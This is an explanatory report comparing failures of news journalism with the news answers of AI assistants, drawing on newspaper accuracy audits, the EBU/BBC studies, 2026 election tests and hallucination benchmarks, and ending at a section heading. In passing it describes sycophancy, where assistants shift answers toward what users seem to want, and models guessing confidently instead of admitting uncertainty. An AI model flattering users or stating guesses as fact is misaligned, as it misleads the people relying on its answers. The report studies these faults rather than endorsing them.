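# Which failures of news journalism reappear in AI assistants

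## How news reports and AI answers are produced

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in conversation, usually with the help of web search. A growing minority of people use them to follow the news. For these people, an assistant does part of the job of newspapers and broadcasters. It selects facts, condenses them and passes them to a reader who usually cannot check them.

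Media researchers have documented for decades that reporters write with authority on subjects they do not know, give fringe views equal standing, simplify under deadline, and rarely correct themselves where readers can see. AI assistants may share these faults because they learned to write partly from news text. But newsrooms and assistants produce text in very different ways, so a fault that looks identical in both may have largely different causes.

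### From assignment to publication

In an invented case, a county water authority publishes a 90-page study of nitrate in tap water. One finding is that a household filter cut nitrate levels by half, but only if the filter was less than six months old. The local newspaper's news editor reads the authority's press release at ten in the morning and gives the story to a reporter who mostly covers the courts.

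Many reporters have no beat, meaning a fixed subject area such as health or crime. In the UK part of the Worlds of Journalism Study, an international survey of journalists, 57% said they worked on or supervised a beat, which leaves about four in ten without one. *UK journalists in the 2020s* (Thurman, Henkel and Thäsler-Kordonouri, 2025) reports that the survey used a representative sample of 1,130 journalists, who answered between September and November 2023. A beat is only a rough sign of expertise, since a new health correspondent may know no medicine. *Comparing news beat structures across 13 countries*, which draws on interviews with newsroom executives, reports that leading quality dailies increasingly divide the work by topic and then split the topics into narrower specialties. Readers of those papers probably have a better chance of reading a story by a specialist than readers of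 a county paper do.

The reporter reads the press release and the study's summary, but not the other 80-odd pages. The reporter calls the water authority's press office, a university chemist and a residents' group, and two of the three call back. The reporter also has other stories to write. The Columbia Journalism Review described one small American paper, the *News-Graphic*, with five people in the newsroom and three issues a week. Its publisher urged each reporter to write three stories per issue, but added that the quota was not strict. Meeting it would mean writing nine stories a week, with about half a working day for each.

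Time affects news reporting at more than one stage. In *A time of uncertainty*, Reich and Godler reconstructed step by step how reporters produced 1,023 news items, and looked separately at the time before the assignment, the time spent on the work and the time between filing and publication. When time was short, reporters cross-checked less and public relations played a larger part.

At four o'clock the reporter files 700 words. The editor cuts the story to 450 to fit the space, asks where the figure of one half comes from, and writes a headline. The story can go on the website immediately but can't appear in print until the next issue.

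Once a news report is published, everyone reads the same text. The chemist, the water authority, a rival reporter and a resident with a three-year-old filter all see the same sentence about filters, and any of them can write in to complain. If the sentence is wrong, the paper has only one text to correct.

### From training to answer

An AI assistant uses a language model, a system trained to produce text by predicting what comes next. Training starts months before anyone asks the assistant a question. The company that builds the model first runs an enormous quantity of text through it, including web pages, books, computer code and news articles. At every point in the text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each "token", which may be only part of a word). The training procedure then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model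 gave to the word that came next. If the text is "the filter cut nitrate levels by half" and the model gave "half" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7. If the probability was 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. The procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the penalty slightly smaller, and repeats this over trillions of words.

This step does not check whether sentences are true. Models learn facts because facts help to predict text, and this works well for facts that appear in thousands of documents. For rarer facts, the model may produce a continuation that fits the style but is false. This is one cause of hallucinations, which are statements the model made up that neither the facts nor its sources support. The model could instead abstain, meaning say that it does not know rather than guess. Predicting text does little to teach that habit, since people seldom publish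 pages about what they don't know.

After this stage, a model continues documents, which is not quite the same as answering questions, so the company trains it further using ratings of its answers. In one common method, people read two answers to the same question and mark the better one. The company trains a second model to predict their choices, then adjusts the first model until its answers get high predicted scores. Much of the rating is now automatic. Another model may grade answers against written guidelines, or a program may check whether a calculation is correct.

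This rating is the closest thing to editing that an assistant's answers get, and it happens in advance. The raters shape the assistant's general habits but never see the answer that a particular user will receive. They can also reward only what they notice, and people tend to notice and like being agreed with. This is one suspected cause of sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user seems to want.

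Training stops at some date, so the model contains nothing about later events. To answer questions about news, the assistant depends on retrieval. It turns the user's question into search queries, receives a list of pages, and copies passages from some of them into the model's input. The model then uses those passages to write its answer, often adding links.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much chatbots' accuracy on current news depends on web search. Over two weeks in February 2026, the researchers asked six chatbots about that day's BBC News reports, 2,100 questions in all. Accuracy was 89–97% with search and, in a separate test, 51–61% without it. Companies have since replaced most of those models, but the newer ones also have a training cut-off.

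Even the lower pair of numbers is well above the 20% that blind guessing among five possible answers would score. Models with no access to the day's news were right more than half the time. Some questions depended on older facts, such as the date on which a Turkish district separated from its neighbour. For the rest, the models presumably chose whatever sounded most likely. Users have no easy way to tell a good guess from a looked-up fact when both are written in the same even tone.

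Retrieval also determines whose reporting an answer uses. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots drew on substantially different sources to answer questions about the same events.

In the invented county, a parent tells an assistant that the baby's bottles contain filtered tap water and asks whether filtering removes the nitrate. The assistant runs a search, finds the authority's press release and the newspaper's story, and writes four sentences within seconds. The company tested the model before releasing it, and automated systems may screen the answer for dangerous content. But no person checks the answer against the 90-page study or reads it before the parent does. A neighbour who words the question differently gets a different answer, perhaps based on different pages. The chemist, who could have spotted a mistake in the newspaper, sees neither answer.

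### How many people get news from assistants

Estimates of how many people get news from AI chatbots depend a good deal on how the pollster words the question. In the United States, 15% of adults said in August 2026 that they get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *News Platform Fact Sheet* (2026), a survey of 5,166 people. Only 3% said they do so often, and 65% said never. By comparison, 70% said they get news at least sometimes from search engines, and 59% from social media. A smaller share of US adults, 8%, had used chatbots for information about the 2026 elections, according to Van Green's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026).

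Surveys that ask about weekly use give lower numbers than Pew's, at about one person in ten. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), which draws on a large international survey, reports that weekly use for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year. The share was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest, and 1% of all respondents called chatbots their main source of news. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) uses a separate survey of six countries, where the share using AI for news tripled in two years, from 3% in 2024 to 6% in 2025 and 9% in 2026.

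It leaves out people who never open an assistant but read AI-written summaries at the top of their search results. In Simon's survey, 57% had seen or used such answers in the previous week. Southern (2026) reported in *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* that 60% of US adults read Google's version, AI Overviews. Most of those searches presumably have nothing to do with news, and the Reuters Institute notes that Google turns the summaries off for certain searches about breaking stories, but someone looking up the background to a story may still get one. The share of people who get some of their news from a language model is therefore probably well above one in ten, though none of these surveys measures it directly.

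Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% told the Reuters Institute that they ask follow-up questions, 35% that they get the latest news, and 33% that they ask how reliable a news source is. Many users therefore want a chatbot to explain the news or judge its sources, which takes more knowledge than retrieving headlines.

Few people choose assistants for their accuracy. In the survey that Simon describes, 64% said one reason they use AI is that it gives faster and easier answers, and 21% said they get more reliable information from it than from other sources. Even so, 72% of those who had used AI for news trusted its answers. The Reuters Institute found much lower trust, with 44% of chatbot users trusting news from chatbots, probably because the two surveys asked different groups different questions.

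Users also check sources inconsistently. Across 27 countries, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often click through to the original source, so fewer than half of the users do so regularly. These figures are self-reported, and people may well overstate a habit that sounds responsible.

### The four failures

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a European Broadcasting Union study that followed up earlier work by the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded more than 3,000 AI answers about the news. They found at least one "significant issue", meaning a flaw that could materially mislead the reader, in almost half. That total covers many kinds of fault. This report focuses on four of them, all familiar from the press.

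Authority without expertise is the habit of writing in an expert's tone without knowing enough about the subject to tell a sound claim from a weak one. This makes calibration worse, meaning that how confident a speaker sounds is a poorer match for how often the speaker is right.

False balance means presenting a well-supported view and a poorly supported one as equally credible. It violates the standard of due weight, which requires giving each view space and credibility in proportion to the evidence or expert support behind it.

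Simplification under deadline happens when a writer short of time or space drops the conditions that made a claim true. Researchers can measure one form of it, overgeneralization, which means stating a finding more broadly than the source did, for example by leaving out the group or amount it applied to.

A newspaper's correction may never reach the people who read the error. The paper may print a small notice on an inside page days later, or change the web version without telling anyone.

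### Symptom, cause and remedy

Carry-over is the reappearance of a press failure in assistants. Whether a failure carries over is really three questions, and they need different evidence.

1. Does the same symptom appear? Anyone can test this from the outside, by comparing articles and answers with their sources and using the same yardstick for both.
2. Does the same cause produce it? Here reading the output is not enough. Someone has to change the suspected cause, say by giving reporters more time or by switching an assistant's search off, and see whether the fault changes too.
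3. Would the same remedy work? The only firm evidence is a trial of the remedy, because a fix can work on a fault for which it was not designed, and can fail on one that looks made for it.

An auditor checking whether an assistant is fit for use often only needs to identify its failures, but someone setting standards for assistants also needs to know how to fix them. A list of bad answers cannot establish whether assistants are merely repeating the faults of the press, because that depends on what caused those answers.

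In the water story, the newspaper and the assistant could overgeneralize in the same way for different reasons. Suppose the editor cut the clause about six months to make the story fit, so the newspaper printed only that filters halve nitrate. Suppose the assistant also left out the condition when it answered the parent, although the press release it had retrieved included it. The assistant had no 450-word space to fill; the model omitted the clause because raters had preferred short, firm answers during training. Another fifty words would probably have saved the clause in the newspaper, but a higher word limit would not by itself change what the model's training had rewarded. A second reader who compares the text with the study might catch the error in both places, though for the assistant that reader would have to be a program. If the assistant had retrieved only the newspaper's story,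 the condition would already have been missing from its source. The cause would then be the editor's cut, and the remedy would be to retrieve the study itself.

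## How often each gets facts wrong

In 1936 Mitchell Charnley of the University of Minnesota mailed 1,000 stories from three Minneapolis daily newspapers to people named in them and asked what was wrong. Those who replied found errors in 46% of the stories. Researchers have now used roughly the same method to check newspapers for ninety years. Error records for AI assistants go back only about two years and are based on a different method.

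### Asking the people in the story

In a typical audit, researchers draw a few hundred signed stories from each of several newspapers. For each story, they find one main source, a person who gave the reporter information, and send that person the text with a questionnaire. The source marks any errors by type, rates the seriousness of each from 1 (minor) to 7 (major), and suggests why it happened. For the invented water story, the questionnaire might go to the university chemist.

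Stray, in a blog post on news accuracy, reproduces a table of American audits from a 2005 paper by the researcher Scott Maier.

| Year | Investigator | Stories with an error | Stories checked | Errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1936 | Charnley | 46% | 591 | 0.77 |
| 1965 | Brown | 41% | 143 | 0.86 |
| 1967 | Berry | 54% | 270 | 1.52 |
| 1968 | Blankenburg | 60% | 332 | 1.17 |
| 1974 | Marshall | 52% | 267 | 1.12 |
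| 1980 | Tillinghast | 47% | 270 | 0.91 |
| 1999 | Maier | 55% | 286 | 1.13 |
| 2005 | Maier and Meyer | 61% | 3,287 | 1.36 |

Much of the rise from 46% to 61% probably comes from a wider definition of error rather than a decline in standards. Charnley counted factual slips, such as wrong names, ages, numbers, addresses and quotations. In 1967 Berry added "subjective" errors, passages that a source considers misleading even if every fact in them is right. Maier counted both kinds. Factual errors alone appeared in 48% of the 2005 stories, almost the same share as Charnley found.

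Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl (2012) used the method in Europe for *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy*. In 2008 they sent sources 200 stories from each of ten regional dailies, five Swiss and five Italian. Sources found factual errors in 60% of the Swiss stories and 52% of the Italian ones, compared with 48% in Maier's American sample.

These numbers do not show that American papers are more accurate, and Porlezza and colleagues warn against that conclusion. Only 15% of the Italian questionnaires came back, so the Italian rate could have been anywhere from 8%, if all the missing ones had reported no errors, to 93%, if they had all reported an error. For the American papers, where 68% replied, the range is about a third to about two thirds. Swiss sources may also be stricter. They reported more errors than American sources but rated them as less serious, and they trusted their newspapers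 more.

Most of the errors were small. The most common factual complaints in the American stories were misquotation (21% of stories), an inaccurate headline (15%) and wrong numbers (13%). American sources rated factual errors 2.8 on average on the seven-point scale. An Irish study from 2009, which Porlezza and colleagues describe, found that only 3.4% of 134 sources rated the errors as serious or very serious.

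Sources can be wrong about errors too. Tillinghast found that reporters often stood by stories their sources had faulted, and concluded that much of the perceived error is a difference of opinion. Blankenburg found that sources were more lenient with reporters they knew personally. The Irish study is somewhat reassuring because its researchers also checked 54 news items themselves and found at least one error in 29 of them (54%). That is close to the rate sources usually report, though the sample was very small.

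The questionnaires also asked sources what caused the errors. American sources blamed the reporter's lack of understanding for 26% of the faulty stories, deadline pressure for 19% and insufficient research for 17%. The Swiss figures were similar, at 27%, 23% and 17%. Only 1% of the time in the US and 2% in Switzerland did respondents say that a source had supplied the wrong information, which is unsurprising because the respondents were themselves the sources. When Lawrence and Grey interviewed both sides in the late 1960s, reporters blamed time pressure and problems inside the newsroom, while sources blamed sensationalism and a lack of personal contact. These are all opinions, and testing them would mean giving reporters more time, or more training in a subject, and counting the errors again.

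### Journalists grade AI answers

In December 2024, the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news and graded 362 answers. It found significant issues in 51% of the answers and significant issues with accuracy in 31%. It published the results in February 2025, in its first study of AI assistants.

The BBC then ran a larger study with the EBU, covering 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. The organisers chose 30 core questions from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each broadcaster translated them if necessary, added a request to use its own reporting where possible, and put them to the free versions of the same four assistants in May and June 2025. Then 271 journalists graded 3,062 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, added opinion and the separation of opinion from fact. Some broadcasters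 had added local questions, so the overall rates cover only the 2,709 answers to core questions.

Of those 2,709 answers, 45% had at least one significant issue. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and included links to pages that did not support the claim and answers with no sources. 20% of answers had significant problems with accuracy, and 14% lacked important context. One answer could count in several of these categories. Including minor issues, the journalists found something wrong in 81% of answers.

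Gemini raised the average considerably, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. The other three assistants ranged from 30% to 37%, and the average without Gemini would have been about 34%. All four had similar rates of accuracy problems, between 18% and 22%, so the 20% figure describes each of them fairly well.

Some mistakes were obvious. More than a month after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named him as the current pope, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. Perplexity told Czech users that the law prohibits surrogacy, though Czech law neither bans nor expressly permits it. Other mistakes took more knowledge to spot. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. According to the source, researchers could examine only 29 of the 219, and climate change had intensified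 25 of those 29.

The assistants seem to have improved between the two studies. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. With samples of 362 and 237 answers, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 8 points. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance. The BBC used paid versions of three assistants in the first round and free versions of all four in the second, which probably worsened the second round's results. But the organisers had to set the later questions further in advance, so fewer were about stories that were still changing, which would have improved them.

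A search found no 2026 repeat of the study. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), which covered an EBU event on AI governance in Geneva in July, still gave the October 2025 figures. Those figures describe free products from mid-2025, and the companies have since replaced most of the models.

### Voting questions in 2026

Tests timed for the US midterm elections are more recent but cover a narrower subject. McQue (2026) reported on one of them for the public radio network NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the test. The researchers copied popular searches word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search features.

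In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, the nonprofit's founder, Gardner (2026), reported that 13.9% of October's answers on how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. Error rates depended more on the product than on the question. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

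Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that some of its safeguards may have been inactive because part of the testing went through its developer interface. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, reports that the nonprofit said it had compared answers from that interface with those from the website and found them similar. Anthropic's point would affect how the products rank more than whether chatbots make errors, since Copilot and ChatGPT made them too.

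Other election tests from 2026 produced very different rates:

- Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a study by Forum AI, which found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections.
- The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, judged 29% of answers to general English-language questions to be incomplete, outdated or inaccurate, as ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports.
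- CyberScoop described follow-up tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan in which the error rates of two models had dropped to zero.

Definitions explain part of this spread. ISD's error rate is 29% if every answer it faulted counts as an error, but most of those were incomplete or unclear. The rate is 12% if only outdated or inaccurate answers count, which ISD treats as potentially misleading to voters, and 6% if only answers that were inaccurate in the narrow sense count. The error rate of zero in CyberScoop's account also depends on the definition. In the same study, ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of the candidates in primary races for governor 88.9% of the time, which is a problem for voters who rely on those lists, even if researchers don't call it an error.

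### Broadcasters as judges

The broadcasters in the EBU study were judging competitors, since an assistant that answers a question about the news may keep a reader away from the broadcaster's website. The publication that reports the 45% also calls for urgent attention from regulators and more control over how assistants use publishers' work. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the grader's own employer as a source, and a journalist who sees a colleague's story garbled may well call the fault significant where an outsider would call it minor.

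The EBU study had several safeguards against bias. It hid the assistants' names from the graders, which could prevent bias against a particular company, such as Google, but not against AI in general, because the graders knew that an AI had written every answer. More relevantly, project teams rechecked each issue marked as significant to confirm that the grader had clear evidence and had classified it correctly, though these checkers worked for the same broadcasters as the graders. Graders did not mark an answer down for using other publishers' reporting, and the organisers did not choose questions for their difficulty. The BBC also reported the fall from 51% to 37%, which suggests that it wasn't only trying to make assistants look bad.

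The objection is strongest for sourcing and added opinion, where the grader had to judge harm to the broadcaster's reputation. It is much weaker for accuracy, because anyone can check who was pope in late May 2025. People with no broadcaster to defend have found similar faults. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes putting the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

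This is better evidence for the kinds of fault the EBU reported than for the 45% figure. To find out whether rivalry raised that number, the EBU could ask outsiders to regrade a few hundred of the same answers without seeing the original marks. Newspaper audits could use a similar check, since government officials were the largest group of sources in the American audit and officials are hardly neutral about stories on their own departments.

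### Why 48% and 20% do not make a ranking

Sources found factual errors in 48% of American newspaper stories, and journalists found significant accuracy problems in 20% of AI answers. These percentages do not establish whether newspapers or assistants are more accurate.

The two rates differ first in how serious an error must be to count. A misspelled word is enough to put a newspaper story among the 48%, while an AI answer counts toward the 20% only if the mistake could materially mislead a reader. Under the EBU's threshold, newspapers would still have the higher rate only if more than 42% of the faulty stories contained a misleading error (0.42 × 48% is about 20%). The low severity ratings suggest that the true share may be below 42%, which would give assistants the higher rate, but nobody graded those stories for whether they could mislead.

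The judges also knew different things. The chemist in the water story knows what they told the reporter, whereas EBU graders checked quotations against the article the assistant cited. If the reporter misquoted the chemist and an assistant copied the misquotation, the newspaper audit would record an error and the EBU's quotation check would not. That check could miss many mistakes, since sources complained of misquotation in about a fifth of American stories. But the chemist may not know whether the story gets the water authority's budget right. The EBU's graders, who sometimes spent hours on a single answer, probably caught errors that a source filling in a form would miss.

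Length matters because both studies count texts with at least one error, and a longer text has more chances to contain one. If each of *n* statements has the same probability *p* of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose a newspaper story makes 40 checkable statements and an AI answer makes 12. These counts are invented but plausible. A 48% error rate for stories then means that about 1.6% of statements are wrong, and a 20% rate for answers means about 1.8%. The large gap almost disappears, and the newspaper is slightly more accurate per statement.

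The formula is only a rough guide, since errors tend to cluster. Maier's sources listed 1.36 errors per story, counting subjective ones. If those errors had been spread randomly across stories, about 74% would have had at least one, but he found 61%. Some stories evidently have many more errors than others, perhaps because a reporter who misunderstands one part of a subject misunderstands the rest. The test by Suzgun and colleagues avoids the problem of length, since each answer was a single choice among five.

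Error rates also depend heavily on the kind of question. Not counting sourcing problems, the EBU's graders found significant issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup games, but in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. The same assistants could have scored far better or worse on a different mix of questions. The newspaper audits used whatever local reporters had written about, from business to culture, and excluded news agency stories. Many of the local stories contained previously unpublished information. Assistants answering news questions mostly restate what reporters have already found out, which ought to be easier than finding it out first.

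### What a fair test would need

The EBU's journalists did not grade any human-written answers, so a reader cannot tell whether 20% is better or worse than a newsroom would have done. The EBU's report acknowledges that all media organisations occasionally make errors of the same type, but argues that they have robust processes for correcting them. Stray, however, estimates that about 3% of newspaper errors get corrected.

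A fair test would give reporters and AI assistants the same task. In the invented county, researchers could give the 90-page nitrate study to several of each and ask each one for 200 words on whether household filters work. The judges would need to have read the study so that they could catch mistakes copied from other coverage. They would mark every statement right or wrong, and rate whether each wrong one could mislead a parent preparing a baby's bottle. Two judges should grade each text separately, because the test cannot detect small differences if they often disagree. The researchers would also remove links and headings so that the judges could not easily guess which texts came from an AI.

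This would compare how well people and assistants handle a source, but readers see their work under different conditions. Editors review newspaper stories, and an assistant may have retrieved a press release instead of the full study. To measure the accuracy of what readers get, researchers would need a second sample of published stories and ordinary answers on the same events, graded in the same way.

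The choice of journalists would also affect the result. In the American audit, the share of stories with factual errors ranged from 42% at the best newspaper to 57% at the worst. When writing about nitrate, an assistant could plausibly make fewer errors than a reporter who usually covers courts, but more than a specialist who has covered water for ten years. A useful human baseline would therefore include both kinds of reporter and give their results separately.

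To reliably detect a difference between error rates of 20% and 15%, such a study would need about 900 texts from each side. If two judges each spent two hours on every text, the grading would take 7,200 hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person. Assistants change faster than that. By the time the EBU published its results in October 2025, ChatGPT's default model had already changed. The human texts would still be usable, though, so researchers could grade them once and repeat only the AI half of the test, with the same questions and documents, whenever a company released a new model.

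## Testing for authority without expertise

A newspaper's house style makes all its reporters sound alike. In the invented county, the courts reporter who spent half a day on nitrate writes in the same short, flat statements as a correspondent who has covered water for ten years. The prose is clear, but readers cannot tell from it how much the writer knew. The problem is worse with an AI assistant, which uses the same default voice for nitrate, tax law and the history of Peru, and has no byline to look up.

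Reporters and AI assistants mislead readers when they write about things they don't know in the same tone as things they do. A reporter who lacks the knowledge can attribute a claim to a chemist, and an assistant can decline to answer. A test for this failure therefore has to record how often the writer is right and, separately, what the writer does when it doesn't know.

### Gell-Mann amnesia

The best-known account of how readers respond to this voice comes from a speech by the novelist Michael Crichton (2002). He described someone who reads a newspaper article on a subject they know well and finds that the reporter has understood nothing, sometimes even reversing cause and effect. The reader then turns to the foreign news and trusts it as if it were more reliable. Crichton called this the Gell-Mann amnesia effect after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, with whom he had once discussed it,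 and joked that the famous name would make the idea seem more important.

The speech attacked speculation in the media, and Crichton said near the beginning that he would follow the trend and offer no facts. The effect therefore began as an anecdote. It combines the claim that experts find newspaper articles on their own subjects badly wrong with the claim that readers forget this a page later.

The accuracy audits come close to measuring the claim about newspapers, because the sources knew the story. The sources rated most errors as minor, and American sources blamed the reporter's lack of understanding for about a quarter of the faulty stories. That is a real problem, though milder than the one Crichton described. Some experts don't see the problem at all. The blog post *Is the Gell-Mann effect overrated?*, by a writer with a doctorate in geometry, reports that the leading newspapers are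 accurate on the non-political subjects the writer knows, though this is one person's experience, as Crichton's was.

Nobody seems to have measured the claim about readers, for newspapers or assistants. The nearest evidence points against it. Researchers led by Brendan Nyhan of Dartmouth College surveyed 2,862 people about newspaper corrections. News Co/Lab's *The Corrections Dilemma* (2023) reports that people who saw a correction understood the facts more accurately afterwards but trusted the outlet's reporting less. One error did make these readers trust the rest of the paper less. However, the outlet had pointed it out to them, while Crichton's reader notices the error alone and has only memory to rely on.

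A direct test would be inexpensive. Researchers could give one group of water chemists a nitrate article containing several mistakes and another group an accurate version, then ask both how far they trust the same newspaper on foreign affairs. If the two groups trust it equally, Crichton was right. The same design would work with two answers from an assistant, one with mistakes and one accurate.

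Even if readers forget, they may not be making much of a mistake. Different people write the physics page and the foreign page, so a bad article by one reporter is weak evidence about another. The two reporters share editors, deadlines and a hiring policy, but in the American audit the error rates of the best and worst newspapers were only 15 percentage points apart. A reader who decided from one terrible article that the paper was the worst in the sample should expect an error rate on its other pages about nine points above the average. The average error rate was already close to half, which is a better reason to be cautious about the foreign page.

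The same model answers an assistant's questions about nitrate and about foreign affairs, so a known error is more informative than one in a newspaper, though perhaps less than it first appears, because a model's knowledge is also uneven. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on six fields, including law, health and software, and found that models from three different companies led in different fields. A chemist who catches an assistant in a mistake about nitrate has learned little about how much it knows of Palestinian politics, but has learned something about what it does when it doesn't know, and that habit probably extends to other subjects.

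### Why models guess

A model that lacks a fact could abstain, but often it doesn't. The most influential explanation comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper written mostly by OpenAI researchers.

Part of their explanation concerns the text-prediction stage of training. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorize them. Under the paper's assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contained no errors. Local news is full of facts like these, such as the date a county changed its nitrate limit.

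Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Later training could teach the model to abstain in such cases, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models rewards guessing instead. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability *p* of being right, giving that answer scores *p* points on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better however small *p* is. Even a model that doesn't know someone's birthday should name a date, since it has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

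Now suppose that a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold chosen by the person setting the test. The expected score for answering becomes

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

This is above zero when *p*(1 − *t*) is greater than (1 − *p*)*t*. The *pt* terms cancel, leaving *p* > *t*. Answering is worthwhile only if the model's chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

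With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points and should abstain. One that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At exactly 75% it makes no difference. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 beside this threshold, but that is a slip. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile above 67%.)

Most tests do not penalize wrong answers. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit. Companies compete on these scores, so they have a reason to prefer models that guess. Search helps a model find facts it lacks, but the scoring still rewards guessing when the search fails.

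The algebra proves which behaviour a test rewards, but not that training on such rewards is why commercial models guess, since companies also train models on people's ratings of answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that those ratings also encourage guessing, because a model rated higher for long, confident answers will learn to make up details.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2025) gives more direct evidence because it experimentally changed the suspected cause, the training reward. It compared models trained with the usual right-or-wrong reward to models whose reward also depended on how well their stated confidence matched the result. The usual reward made calibration worse, while the other improved it without lowering accuracy. However, these were research models that stated their confidence as a number, which is quite different from the tone of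 a commercial assistant.

### Separating knowledge from guessing

Jackson and colleagues at the firm Artificial Analysis built AA-Omniscience to measure guessing separately from knowledge. The original version had 6,000 questions with short, exact answers, covering 42 topics. One question asks for the heating value of a certain kind of coal coke, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" counts as partly correct, "28.0" counts as wrong, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as an abstention. Models have no access to search and are instructed to answer only if they are confident. Another model grades the answers.

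The test produces an accuracy figure, which is the share of all questions answered correctly, and what the firm calls a hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions).

The rate excludes questions the model answered correctly. It is the share of the remaining questions on which the model stated something false instead of abstaining or giving a partial answer.

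In fall 2026 the leading models differed widely on this measure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate of any model, at 4%, and that Claude Opus 5.5 was at 50%.

Suppose two assistants each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, one guesses at the 59% rate and the other at the 4% rate. The first gives about 24 wrong answers and abstains or answers partly on 16. The second gives about 2 wrong answers and abstains or answers partly on 38. An ordinary leaderboard would show a tie, because both have an accuracy of 60%. But a user who gets a full answer from the first assistant gets a correct one 60 times out of 84 (71%), compared with 60 out of 62 (97%) from the second.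 With the 3-point penalty for errors, the first would score −12 and the second 54.

Real models also differ in how many questions they can answer correctly. Gemini 4 Argon got only 48% of the questions right, and its caution left about half of them without a full answer. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is correct answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions. Both models scored 46, so Fable 5.1 must have given about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions and Argon about 2. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

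| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence threshold | Claude Fable 5.1 (68 right, 22 wrong) | Gemini 4 Argon (48 right, 2 wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 68 | 48 |
| 1 | 50% | 46 | 46 |
| 3 | 75% | 2 | 42 |
| 9 | 90% | −130 | 30 |

The penalty in the top row is about right for a pub quiz, but even the one in the bottom row may be too lenient for a parent asking whether tap water is safe for a baby. The table assumes that each model behaves the same whatever the penalty, but a model that could judge its own knowledge well would abstain more often if the question stated a heavier penalty.

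Guessing and knowledge can also change independently over time. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had a guessing rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, with only a modest gain in accuracy. OpenAI had evidently reduced guessing without teaching the model many more facts. The rate then rose again, from 50% for GPT-6 Astra in October to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, even though GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy of any model. The October and November figures come from a newer version of the test, which dropped questions that had become too easy, so they are not comparable with the September figures (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

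Anyone quoting a "hallucination rate" should check what it is a percentage of. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra's rate as 4.2% in its launch post, then changed it to 2% later that afternoon, Fortune (2026) reported. Within a week, Artificial Analysis published a figure of 51% for the same model. Both companies could be right, because "hallucination rate" can refer to quite different measurements.

### Running the test on an assistant

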